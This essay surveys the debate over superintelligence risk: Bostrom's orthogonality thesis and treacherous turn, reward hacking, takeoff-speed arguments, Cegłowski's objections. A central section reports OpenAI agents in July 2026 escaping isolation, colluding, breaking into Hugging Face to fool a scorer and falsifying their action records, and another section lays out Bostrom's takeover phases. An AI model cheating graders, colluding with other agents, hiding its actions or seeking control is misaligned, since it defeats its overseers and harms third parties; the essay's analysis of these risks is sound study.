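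The paperclip maximizer combines the two theses. In *Superintelligence*, an AI managing a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom also describes "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. If the goal is to make people smile, the surest method may be to paralyse their faces into smiles. The machine may understand that its designers meant something else, but because its goal is to produce smiles, it would use that knowledge only if doing so helped produce them.

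Even a modest goal can lead to the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine built to make just 32 paperclips. Suppose that when it finishes, it assigns a 99% probability to having made them correctly, and that each check removes nine tenths of the remaining uncertainty. The first check raises that probability by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so a machine with no other goals keeps checking and gathers resources to check with. If each check carried a penalty equal to 0.05 percentage points, the machine would stop after two. The endless checking therefore depends on a design in which nothing competes with the goal.

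In the treacherous turn, a machine with unsafe goals behaves well only until it is strong enough to defeat its makers. Suppose good behaviour gets the machine 30% of what it wants, a successful revolt would get it everything, and a failed one nothing. It should revolt only when its chance of success is above 30%. While that chance is 1%, it acts exactly like a machine with safe goals.

An agent could turn against people without having long planned to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with people because this happens to produce more digits of pi. If destroying them would later produce more, the agent would switch to that at once.

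A good test record is less reassuring the better a dangerous system can hide. If 10% of systems are dangerous, safe ones pass every test, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of giving itself away in each test, then five passes cut the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 0.35%. If dangerous systems hide perfectly, the probability stays at 10% after any number of passes. Bostrom showed that perfect hiding is conceivable, but not how close real systems would come to it.

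### Whether intelligence brings morality

David Deutsch, the physicist whose ideas helped persuade Richard Meadows to stop worrying, challenges the orthogonality thesis. He argues that people differ from other animals, and from existing programs, because they can create new explanations, and that no explanation is in principle beyond such a mind. He also holds that moral knowledge is objective and grows, like scientific knowledge, when people propose ideas and criticize them. On this view, a machine that could create explanations could also criticize its own goals, and would discover that some of them are bad. A machine that could not question its goal of making paperclips would lack the ability to create new explanations, which was supposed to make it unstoppable.

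Bostrom replies in his paper that even if there are objective moral facts, and even if anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever else that understanding requires. Criticism also needs a standard, so a machine can keep criticizing its plans for making too few paperclips without ever considering whether paperclips matter.

Deutsch can point out that human morality has improved as knowledge has grown. But this took centuries, with terrible reversals, and many clever people have done things they knew to be wrong. A machine might also do great harm before it reached good values. Few people who work on AI safety accept Deutsch's claim as a safeguard, since nobody could check it before building the machine. Even someone who thinks he is probably right has reason to want other protection.

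### Possible and likely

If the orthogonality thesis is true, dangerous minds are possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build one. An engineer could design a bridge that falls down in a light wind, but that possibility alone doesn't make drivers worry about bridges. Bostrom notes that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

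People on both sides confuse the two questions. Critics point out that nobody would want to build a paperclip maximizer, but that is irrelevant to whether one could exist. Defenders sometimes answer doubts about real systems by repeating that a paperclip maximizer is possible, which was much of Goertzel's complaint in 2010.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom also predicted that a machine with a goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This was a sensible guess if programmers were going to write the goal down, because "count the grains" is short and nobody has managed to write out what people value. Language models have made the guess look doubtful, because training on human writing gives a model a rough version of human tastes and manners, and nobody has a dependable way to train a network to care only about sand. It remains unclear how well the rough version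 will hold up as systems become more capable and work with less supervision.

### The objections from machine learning

In Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is separate from its search for plans. A programmer would write the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. A trained network contains no such rule. Its abilities and tendencies developed together in the same weights, so it has no written goal to take too literally. Its tendencies may be more like a large collection of habits, each applying in some situations, than a single ambition.

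This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that misreads its instructions, but it is a weaker reason to think that trained systems won't pursue goals. People have no written utility function either, and some pursue one aim for decades. If a network does acquire a goal, no line of code states it, so nobody can check that it is the right one by reading the code.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner doubted that reward becomes a trained network's goal. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner did not expect ordinary training to produce such agents, because training strengthens whatever computations came before a reward, and those may be about pizza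 rather than reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the claim to training methods that adjust the network directly in this way.

Readers have asked Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, whether reward hacking proves him wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model may write the expected test results into a program without fixing the fault. Turner answers that such a model has found an unintended solution to the task, which is different from seeking ways to trigger the reward for its own sake.

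Turner's argument counts only against the fear that a capable system will want its reward signal above all else. It leaves open what the system will want, and a goal that merely went along with reward in training could be just as harmful. Training of this kind might also produce a network that works out how someone will grade its work and aims for a good grade. His distinction would then matter less in practice, because a system that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims for reward would usually do the same things.

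Developers also have a commercial reason to train systems that pursue goals. They increasingly train agents on jobs that last for hours or days. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle scores worse than one that finds another way, so training favours persistence. ndurner's *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, a July 2026 briefing for people who use AI agents, points out that professional users of coding tools depend on this persistence. That makes a single-minded planner a more plausible product than it was when chatbots only answered questions. But an agent can persist at a task for an afternoon without having any goals beyond that task.

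Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had often said that human values are complicated and that this makes alignment hard. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that this ability would improve. Developers could therefore use a model like it to judge outcomes for another system. This requires a model that gives its judgments when people ask, since a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. At the top of the post, Barnett asked readers not to conclude that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

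If Barnett is right, stating what people want is no longer the main obstacle, and the examples of smiles and paperclips are less persuasive than they were. Nobody today would give a powerful agent the single word "smile" as its goal when it can read a long description and answer questions about it. MIRI's supporters reply that the hard part was always making a machine care about the right things, and that a machine can be good at judging which outcomes people want without caring about them.

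Relying on a judge has another problem, which the older literature calls edge instantiation. The outcome with the highest score may be a strange one that nobody wanted. Suppose a judge rates a million plans and gets only ten wrong, but scores those ten higher than any good plan. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never get one of the ten, but a system that picks the plan with the highest score always will. A judge that is good enough for everyday advice may therefore be unsafe as a target for a very capable optimizer. Developers can reduce the danger by searching less hard, or by having people check the winning plan, provided those people can understand it.

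Quintin Pope, who had helped Turner develop his ideas about reward, made the most optimistic case. Pope (2023) argued in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that human values are less complicated than Yudkowsky believes and that machines can learn them through deep learning. He also objected to reasoning from the enormous variety of possible minds, because real minds come from particular learning processes and probably make up a much smaller and less varied group. On this view, a machine that learned from human writing is not a random draw from all possible minds, and its values may carry over to new situations better than Bostrom feared. Pope also rejected the comparison between alignment and computer security, where a single overlooked flaw can let an attacker in.

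Current chatbots give Pope some support, since they handle a wide variety of requests that nobody foresaw and mostly respond decently. However, they do this in situations where people can see and correct them. In those situations, a model that has learned to act decently would look the same as one that has learned to satisfy its graders. The two would behave differently only where decent conduct earns a low score, or where nobody could stop a system that behaved badly. Good behaviour in training does not establish how a model would act in those cases.

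Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Their complaint applies strongly to the treacherous turn, because nobody can test a prediction of good behaviour now and disaster later until the disaster comes. Some related claims are easier to test. If training for high scores produces systems that break rules to get them, people should be able to observe this well before any system is superintelligent.

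### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their skill at computer security. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

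OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their instructions made clear that they could use only one specified weakness in each piece of software and that other methods would fail. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat.

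METR found that the agents broke in to learn how to fool the scorer, the software that marked the test. Early reports said they had broken in to steal answers, but they already had a general method for producing the right answers within hours of starting to communicate. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have had full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

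METR used a model to sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in their written reasoning during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
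| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis found that the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents were Sol. Nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable.

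Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One continued, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human.

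### Bostrom's mechanism or something more ordinary

Before METR's report came out, ndurner argued that the agents had used forbidden means to reach the goal OpenAI gave them and had no goal beyond it. OpenAI had also switched off some of the usual safeguards and left open a route to the internet. The briefing also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that reward hacking of this sort doesn't imply instrumental convergence. By this account, the agents did not try to preserve themselves or their goals, and did not resist when Hugging Face shut them out.

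METR's findings support part of this. The agents were trying to pass a test, and none of the motives in the table is an ambition for the wider world. When they lost access to Hugging Face, some noted it and waited. They tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but wherever METR found them giving a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They also left their reasoning in plain view, which an agent hiding a long-term plan would not do.

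The more ordinary account is weaker on resources. Two thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later, and some wrote about increasing the whole group's general abilities. Bostrom predicted that agents would pursue means like these, which would help with almost any goal. OpenAI also reported that its agents compromised more of the company's systems after 13 July, a period METR did not examine.

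Survival is a harder case. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help others to cheat. Bostrom's argument allows for this apparent lack of self-preservation, since he had said that software agents that can easily copy themselves might care little whether any one copy survived. He did expect them to protect their goals, but these agents were helping others with different tasks, often lowering their own scores, which an agent that cared only about its own result would not do. A researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings. That training may fully explain the behavior, or the agents may also have picked up something like loyalty from human writing.

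The incident neither confirms nor refutes Turner's claim. An agent with an impossible task could get only the reward, so it never faced the choice he described between completing the task and getting the reward. But agents that try to take control of the scorer are closer to the behaviour he doubted than a model that writes expected results into a program. Agents that gave up their own scores for the group are further from that behaviour.

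The incident is relevant to the treacherous turn mainly through Bostrom's example of an agent that cooperates as long as cooperation benefits it. An agent that solves a task honestly normally gets a passing score too. When the task was impossible, agents could get a passing score only dishonestly, and many did. No agent had to plan this in advance, and someone who had seen only solvable tasks would not have learned whether an agent preferred honesty or a passing score. The transcripts did not show the stronger version, in which a machine knowingly hides its aims until it can win. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

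Other incidents from the same summer look more like mistakes that a system with good goals could make. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during security exercises. According to ndurner, a partner had left the internet connection open, so Claude mistakenly believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

Developers have also corrected some known faults. Bradley says that they largely solved the problem of models cheating on coding tests while building better coding agents, and he expects them to fix each new form of reward hacking in turn. Companies have a strong interest in doing so, since customers don't want tools that fake results. But Fortune (2026) later reported that METR could not confidently assess the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often.

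Correcting visible faults can also make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks out of 1,000 and its developers catch 90 of those cases. If they train away everything they can catch, the measured rate of cheating falls from 9% to zero and the real rate falls from 10% to 1%. That is a large improvement, but the developers can't detect any of the cheating that remains. If the training has also taught the model to cheat less visibly, the real rate will be above 1%.

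The evidence fits an ordinary cause better than a hidden goal. Developers rewarded high scores, gave some agents tasks they could not do, and failed to contain the agents. The same cause can still have serious effects in a more capable system. If companies hand over safety research to models whose main goal is a high score, they may get work that is convincing but wrong. The surest way for a powerful enough system to get a high score might be to control the people who award it.

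## Whether one system could gain control of the world

A machine with harmful goals is less dangerous if people or other machines can stop it. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on one project getting so far ahead that nobody can stop its machine. He calls a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The project, or its machine, could use that lead to form what he calls a singleton, a single agency that can settle the world's major conflicts and faces no serious opponent.

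### Why the leader might pull away

In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes on Bostrom's fifth chapter, Katja Grace explained that he compares the length of the takeoff with the leading project's head start over the next one. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably complete it before any rival begins its own. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader's methods. If it lasts months or years, the leader may or may not finish before a rival starts.

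Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If the amount of work their systems can do doubles every two years, the leader's system can do 19% more than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's can do 64 times as much, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times as much. Bostrom also expects progress to speed up during the takeoff, so a rival that starts slightly later could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

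The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and whether governments intervene. Bostrom thinks a small team could win if most of the insights it needed were already public. A government could easily watch a very large project but might never notice a small one kept secret from the start.

Bostrom thinks a machine with such a lead would be more likely to use it than a group of people, who have to worry about one another's loyalty and tend to avoid enormous gambles. Members of Grace's reading group compared this with the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third said that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of hegemony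 or destruction, but that a machine without aversion to risk might accept one.

### Turning intelligence into power

In his sixth chapter Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help a machine take control. Grace's *Superintelligence 8* gives their uses.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
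| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do together. A machine that hacks better than any person doesn't qualify if the world's defenders, with all their software, can still match it. But he thinks a machine very good at AI research could give itself the other abilities.

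Bostrom pictures a takeover in four phases. Researchers build a system that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. The system then takes over most of that work, sets off an intelligence explosion and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan, behaving well so that nobody shuts it down. Finally it acts openly, perhaps by first killing people to remove opposition. The scenario applies only if the machine has no intellectual equals and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

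*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom changes what he means by intelligence. His argument for an explosion needs a single quantity that feeds its own growth, but the superpowers he describes are many very different skills, and a brilliant designer of AI systems might be hopeless at persuading people. A commenter answered that a machine could improve several skills at once. Language models have done roughly that on existing tests, though no test measures the ability to outmanoeuvre the rest of the world.

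The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence has to bring more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis suggested that the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse.

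Engineers have their own reasons to doubt the later phases. A program that passes every test can fail on its first day of use because a file is missing, another company has changed its software, or a customer does something nobody foresaw. A machine could not fully rehearse a takeover, because it would lack information about the people and equipment it would face. In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier, since being smarter than the cat would not help. He also recalled the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which the birds survived by scattering.

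If a takeover needs 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a 36% chance of success. If the machine can detect each failure and retry the step once at the same odds, that chance rises to 95%. Engineers make unreliable systems reliable in much the same way. But the machine can retry only if the first failure did not expose it, so the engineer's objection is strongest against a plan that has to stay secret. Cegłowski's examples also involve single contests. People generally decide where cats live and whether they breed, and Australian farmers eventually had more success against emus with fences and bounties.

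Grace's reading group also discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions after arriving with a few hundred men. Critics of the comparison pointed out that European diseases and local rebels were responsible for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that a machine could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the machine advising one side and somehow ending up in charge. That would require less hardware than a robot army, but it would expose the plan to more people who might misunderstand it, leak it or change sides.

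### Hanson's case against a single winner

Robin Hanson thinks one project is unlikely to get such a lead. He debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on the blog they shared, and again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Hanson accepted that machines would eventually beat people at nearly all mental work and that this might greatly speed up economic growth. But he could not see how one project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, could outgrow everyone else within weeks.

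Hanson argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that brains and programs do those tasks with many specialized parts. A system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good parts, so a project could pull away only by improving most of them much faster than the whole world could. "There's no one place to improve it," he wrote in a passage that Brundage quotes in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that something powerful called industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to rule the town.

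Better software helps people write better software, but it helps a project's rivals too. If the project keeps its improvements secret, it loses the income from selling them. Grace similarly argued that a lone inventor of writing would have gained little by keeping it to themselves to seize power.

Hanson is an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher. He wrote that in that time he never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs, and that getting many details right mattered more. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that innovation in general consists mostly of small steps, with an occasional bigger one.

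Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Evolution changed fairly little between the two, yet people can design nuclear power plants, though none of their ancestors were selected for that ability. He inferred that some improvements raise ability across many fields at once. A project that found such an improvement first might leave its rivals behind even if they had better tools for each task.

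Later AI research partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Larger models have tended to improve at many tasks together, so the broad improvements Yudkowsky described do exist. But they took many refinements and enormous spending, and several companies achieved them at nearly the same time, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks much too long, but his argument about competition doesn't depend on it.

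### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, developed this gradual view. In a 2014 guest note for Grace's reading group, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be comparable to $10 trillion of spending, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time. A commenter objected that the team could steal wealth or gain control of armies without matching the whole economy. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to theft, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a very rich company's assets. Leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year. A company spending $50 billion would need only a 200-fold productivity gain to reach the same $10 trillion, but it would have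 to get there before equally rich rivals.

In February 2018 Christiano argued more fully that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. The worse version would have nearly as large an effect on the world, so by the time the strongest systems arrived, weaker ones would already have transformed the economy and strengthened the leader's competitors. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern.

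Christiano also proposed a test, which AI Impacts presents alongside Bostrom's categories. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the 3% or so of recent decades doubles output in about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than any past growth in the world economy, and Bostrom would call it moderate if it took several years.

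Yudkowsky argued that a slightly less capable machine could have a much smaller effect on the world. A chimpanzee has most of a human's brain design, but chimpanzees have had nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will aim for it at every stage. Yudkowsky also expects small gains in capability to change behaviour abruptly. A machine that can hide only 95% of what it does has reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but a slightly more capable one that can hide everything may misbehave. His main forecast is that economic growth will stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies. He doubts that weaker AI will spread through the economy fast enough to show up in growth figures, because regulators and institutions will hold it back.

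Even smooth progress in AI could fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI starts at 0.05% of a world economy of 100 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output over the next four years is 103, 111, 159 and 612. Although AI grew at the same rate throughout, output nearly quadrupled in the fourth year without having doubled over the four years before, so people watching growth figures may get little warning.

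Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts are closer than they seem from their debate. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The race so far

World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived before 2029, as Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not, there would hardly be time for the four-year doubling. The takeoff would then probably count as fast on Christiano's test, even if the technology had improved gradually.

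Competition between developers has fit the gradual view better than Bostrom's. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leaders by about four months. If one company had begun to pull away as Bostrom describes, and had released its models as it went, it should have kept the lead for longer and longer periods.

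These figures cover only models that outsiders can use or test. A developer may keep its best model, the one that would matter in an intelligence explosion, for its own researchers. Counting such models raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. Release dates also reflect safety checks, the cost of running a model and the timing of a rival's launch. A company could therefore appear to be in a close race while its private lead grew. Its rivals may have unreleased models too, so the public figures could also exaggerate a lead. A company that holds back its products also gives up revenue that it needs for chips. Even so, an index of released models is least informative when one developer is pulling ahead in private, which is the case Bostrom worries about.

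A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in a gradual but rapid takeoff. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast as it once did, a lead that used to take 30 years to close shrinks to that range, and four months is just inside it. Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy, at best one among many, and progress today is far below 100 times its historical pace. His argument still undermines the idea that companies a few months apart must remain roughly equal in power.

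### Whether the danger needs an explosion

Several routes to disaster do not need a sudden jump in AI capability. Sceptics therefore cannot infer, as they sometimes do, that AI poses no great danger because a jump is unlikely. Gradual progress does make some disasters less likely, because people can study the failures of weaker systems and no single team has to get everything right at the first attempt. Alexander concludes that someone who expects a slow takeoff should put more effort into influencing governments and companies, and less into perfecting every technical detail in advance.

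A leader can widen its lead without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on the geopolitics of AGI, models several ways this could happen. In one, a company that deploys its AI widely collects more data from real use, which helps it improve the product and deploy it more widely still. In another, it spends its profits on more chips, which bring in more profits. The chip advantage can keep growing even if rivals obtain the same software fairly freely. Both loops are slower than the one Bostrom describes, so governments would have more opportunities to interrupt them. A group of people might also gain control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger, and it could happen even if the machines obeyed their owners perfectly.

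A machine could also cause a catastrophe without achieving complete world domination. If it helped start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed the machine itself, it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

Many systems could also displace human control together, with none of them in charge. Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, described such an outcome in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). In his scenario, companies and governments give machines measurable goals, such as increasing profit or reducing reported crime, and the machines get better at improving those numbers than at serving the purposes behind them. People gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. Jan Kulveit and colleagues add in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that states and companies have served human interests partly because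 they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines replace people in those roles, states and companies have less reason to serve human interests, even if each machine does what its owner wants.

Hanson doubts that one machine will suddenly take over the world, but he does not think humans will stay in charge. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports that he expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, and that the beings who rule it will probably not be very similar to us. Hanania still considers him more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because Hanson does not insist that any of this will happen within the lifetimes of people now alive. But Hanson's argument against a single winner is less reassuring than some people who repeat it think.

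A world of many systems might be safer if they restrained one another. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that intelligent agents and humans should live under a kind of constitution. People would probably be too slow to police the machines, but other machines could do it if each had an interest in stopping violations. This works only if the machines don't join forces against the people they are supposed to protect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been given different tasks and still helped one another to cheat. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would act. But a society that runs on copies of a few models would be vulnerable to the same collusion.

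In November 2026 Noah Smith questioned whether an intelligence explosion matters as much as the debate assumes. He wrote that in about three years AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated the world's mathematicians, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. At the current steady rate, he expects machines to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and to seem godlike within the lifetimes of people now alive. On this view, steady progress would produce much the same result as an explosion, somewhat later.

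Smith assumes that the steady rate will last, which anyone who expects a shortage of chips or good ideas will dispute. He also says little about who would be in control at the end. If superhuman AI arrives over fifteen years, with several companies close together, people have time to catch faults and change laws that they would not have if it arrived in fifteen days. Smith partly accepts this, because he thinks slowing AI down to let safety research catch up might work if progress is steady, but not in an explosion. But the extra years protect people only if they use them, and a company seven weeks from losing its lead has little reason to wait.

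## Whose judgement to trust, and whether to act under doubt

Few people can check every step of Bostrom's argument, so their view of it depends partly on their view of the people who believe it. Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer who spoke against the argument in Zagreb in October 2016, attacked both the argument and its believers. He argued that several steps were wrong, and that the belief was bad for those who held it whether or not anyone could refute it.

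### Cegłowski's talk

In the text he published on Idle Words, Cegłowski lists six premises that the argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, and electronics could in principle copy what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
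5. A mind on a computer would work at a computer's speed and could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

The sixth premise is stronger than Bostrom's argument requires, because a machine doesn't have to want to improve if its developers use it to help develop its successor, as they now do. Cegłowski also presents the explosion as inevitable once someone accepts the premises, which Bostrom never claimed.

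He then gives eleven objections, three of which make the same point about power.

| Cegłowski's name for it | Objection |
|---|---|
| Woolly definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it can be maximized |
| Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat, emus | Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures |
| Slavic pessimism | People can't build a secure webcam, so they won't get a self-modifying mind right first time |
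| Complex motivations | A complex mind would have complex motives, unlike a paperclip maximizer |
| Actual AI | Recent successes came from feeding data to simple networks, which a system can't improve by repeated tweaking |
| My roommate | The cleverest person he knew lay around playing World of Warcraft |
| Brain surgery | Nobody can make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the relevant part of his own brain |
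| Childhood | A new mind would need years of contact with people and the world |
| Gilligan's Island | Intelligence belongs to civilizations, so the best chip designers would be helpless on a desert island |

The objection from actual AI has partly held up, since nobody has found one part that a system can keep adjusting to make itself smarter. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of objections like Cegłowski's, answers only that a system could improve its strategy for reaching its goals. Practice at the AI companies provides a better answer, since a model can work on its successor without modifying itself.

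Cegłowski thought people might have to look after a young AI for decades, but a large training run takes weeks or months, and a company can then copy the result as often as its computers allow. His lazy roommate is also a poor guide to how an AI would behave, because developers reward models for finishing tasks and wouldn't sell one that did nothing.

His Slavic pessimism is a reason to think the danger is greater. If people can't secure a webcam, they probably can't secure a superintelligence either, and OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 supports his view. His objection counts against any plan to perfect a machine's values in advance, but Bostrom's warning doesn't depend on such a plan succeeding.

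In the second half of the talk, Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their case might seem irrefutable, but their robes and remote compound would still be good reasons not to join them. He called judging by such signs the outside view, and examining the arguments on their merits the inside view. He didn't fully trust his own judgement of the arguments, because late-night radio programmes about conspiracies had often persuaded him.

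He thought belief in superintelligence looked like a religion from the outside. Believers hold that the machine will know everything, be able to do anything, and either save people or damn them, so they must act at once, and they need money. He counted four ways they hoped to live for ever, from medical nanotechnology to backups of a simulated world. He thought the belief made young programmers grandiose, because trillions of future lives would outweigh any present problem, and gave rich men an excuse to seek power before a machine did. He called this pursuit of power "AI cosplay", and said that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be trying to acquire the six superpowers on Bostrom's list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

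The science writer John Horgan makes the comparison today, with less amusement. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls that he treated the singularity as a harmless joke when he debated Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 2008. He still calls it a cult, but ChatGPT surprised him. Some of the world's richest men now hold versions of the belief and have grown close to the American government, and he fears what they will do more than he fears a superintelligence.

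All this evidence about people is a good reason to discount their testimony, because someone who believes in superintelligence out of a hope for immortality tells us little about computers. But it can't show that any of the six premises is false. One of Cegłowski's complaints in this half does concern the argument itself. He said that the subject could not be studied by experiment, which was largely fair in 2016. Researchers have since measured how much AI speeds up AI research and watched agents break out of a test, though they still can't test what a superintelligence would do.

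Cegłowski opened his talk with a fear that sounded just as apocalyptic: before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and Cegłowski notes that they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He later says that our understanding of the mind is like seventeenth-century alchemy. If so, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, which undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

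### Whether builders are better judges

People who build AI systems have seen impressive demonstrations fail in front of customers. They can often tell a solid result from one that depends on lucky settings, as Michael Littman did when he tried to replicate published work. They also know which problems nobody has a method for, and those at the leading companies use new models before outsiders do.

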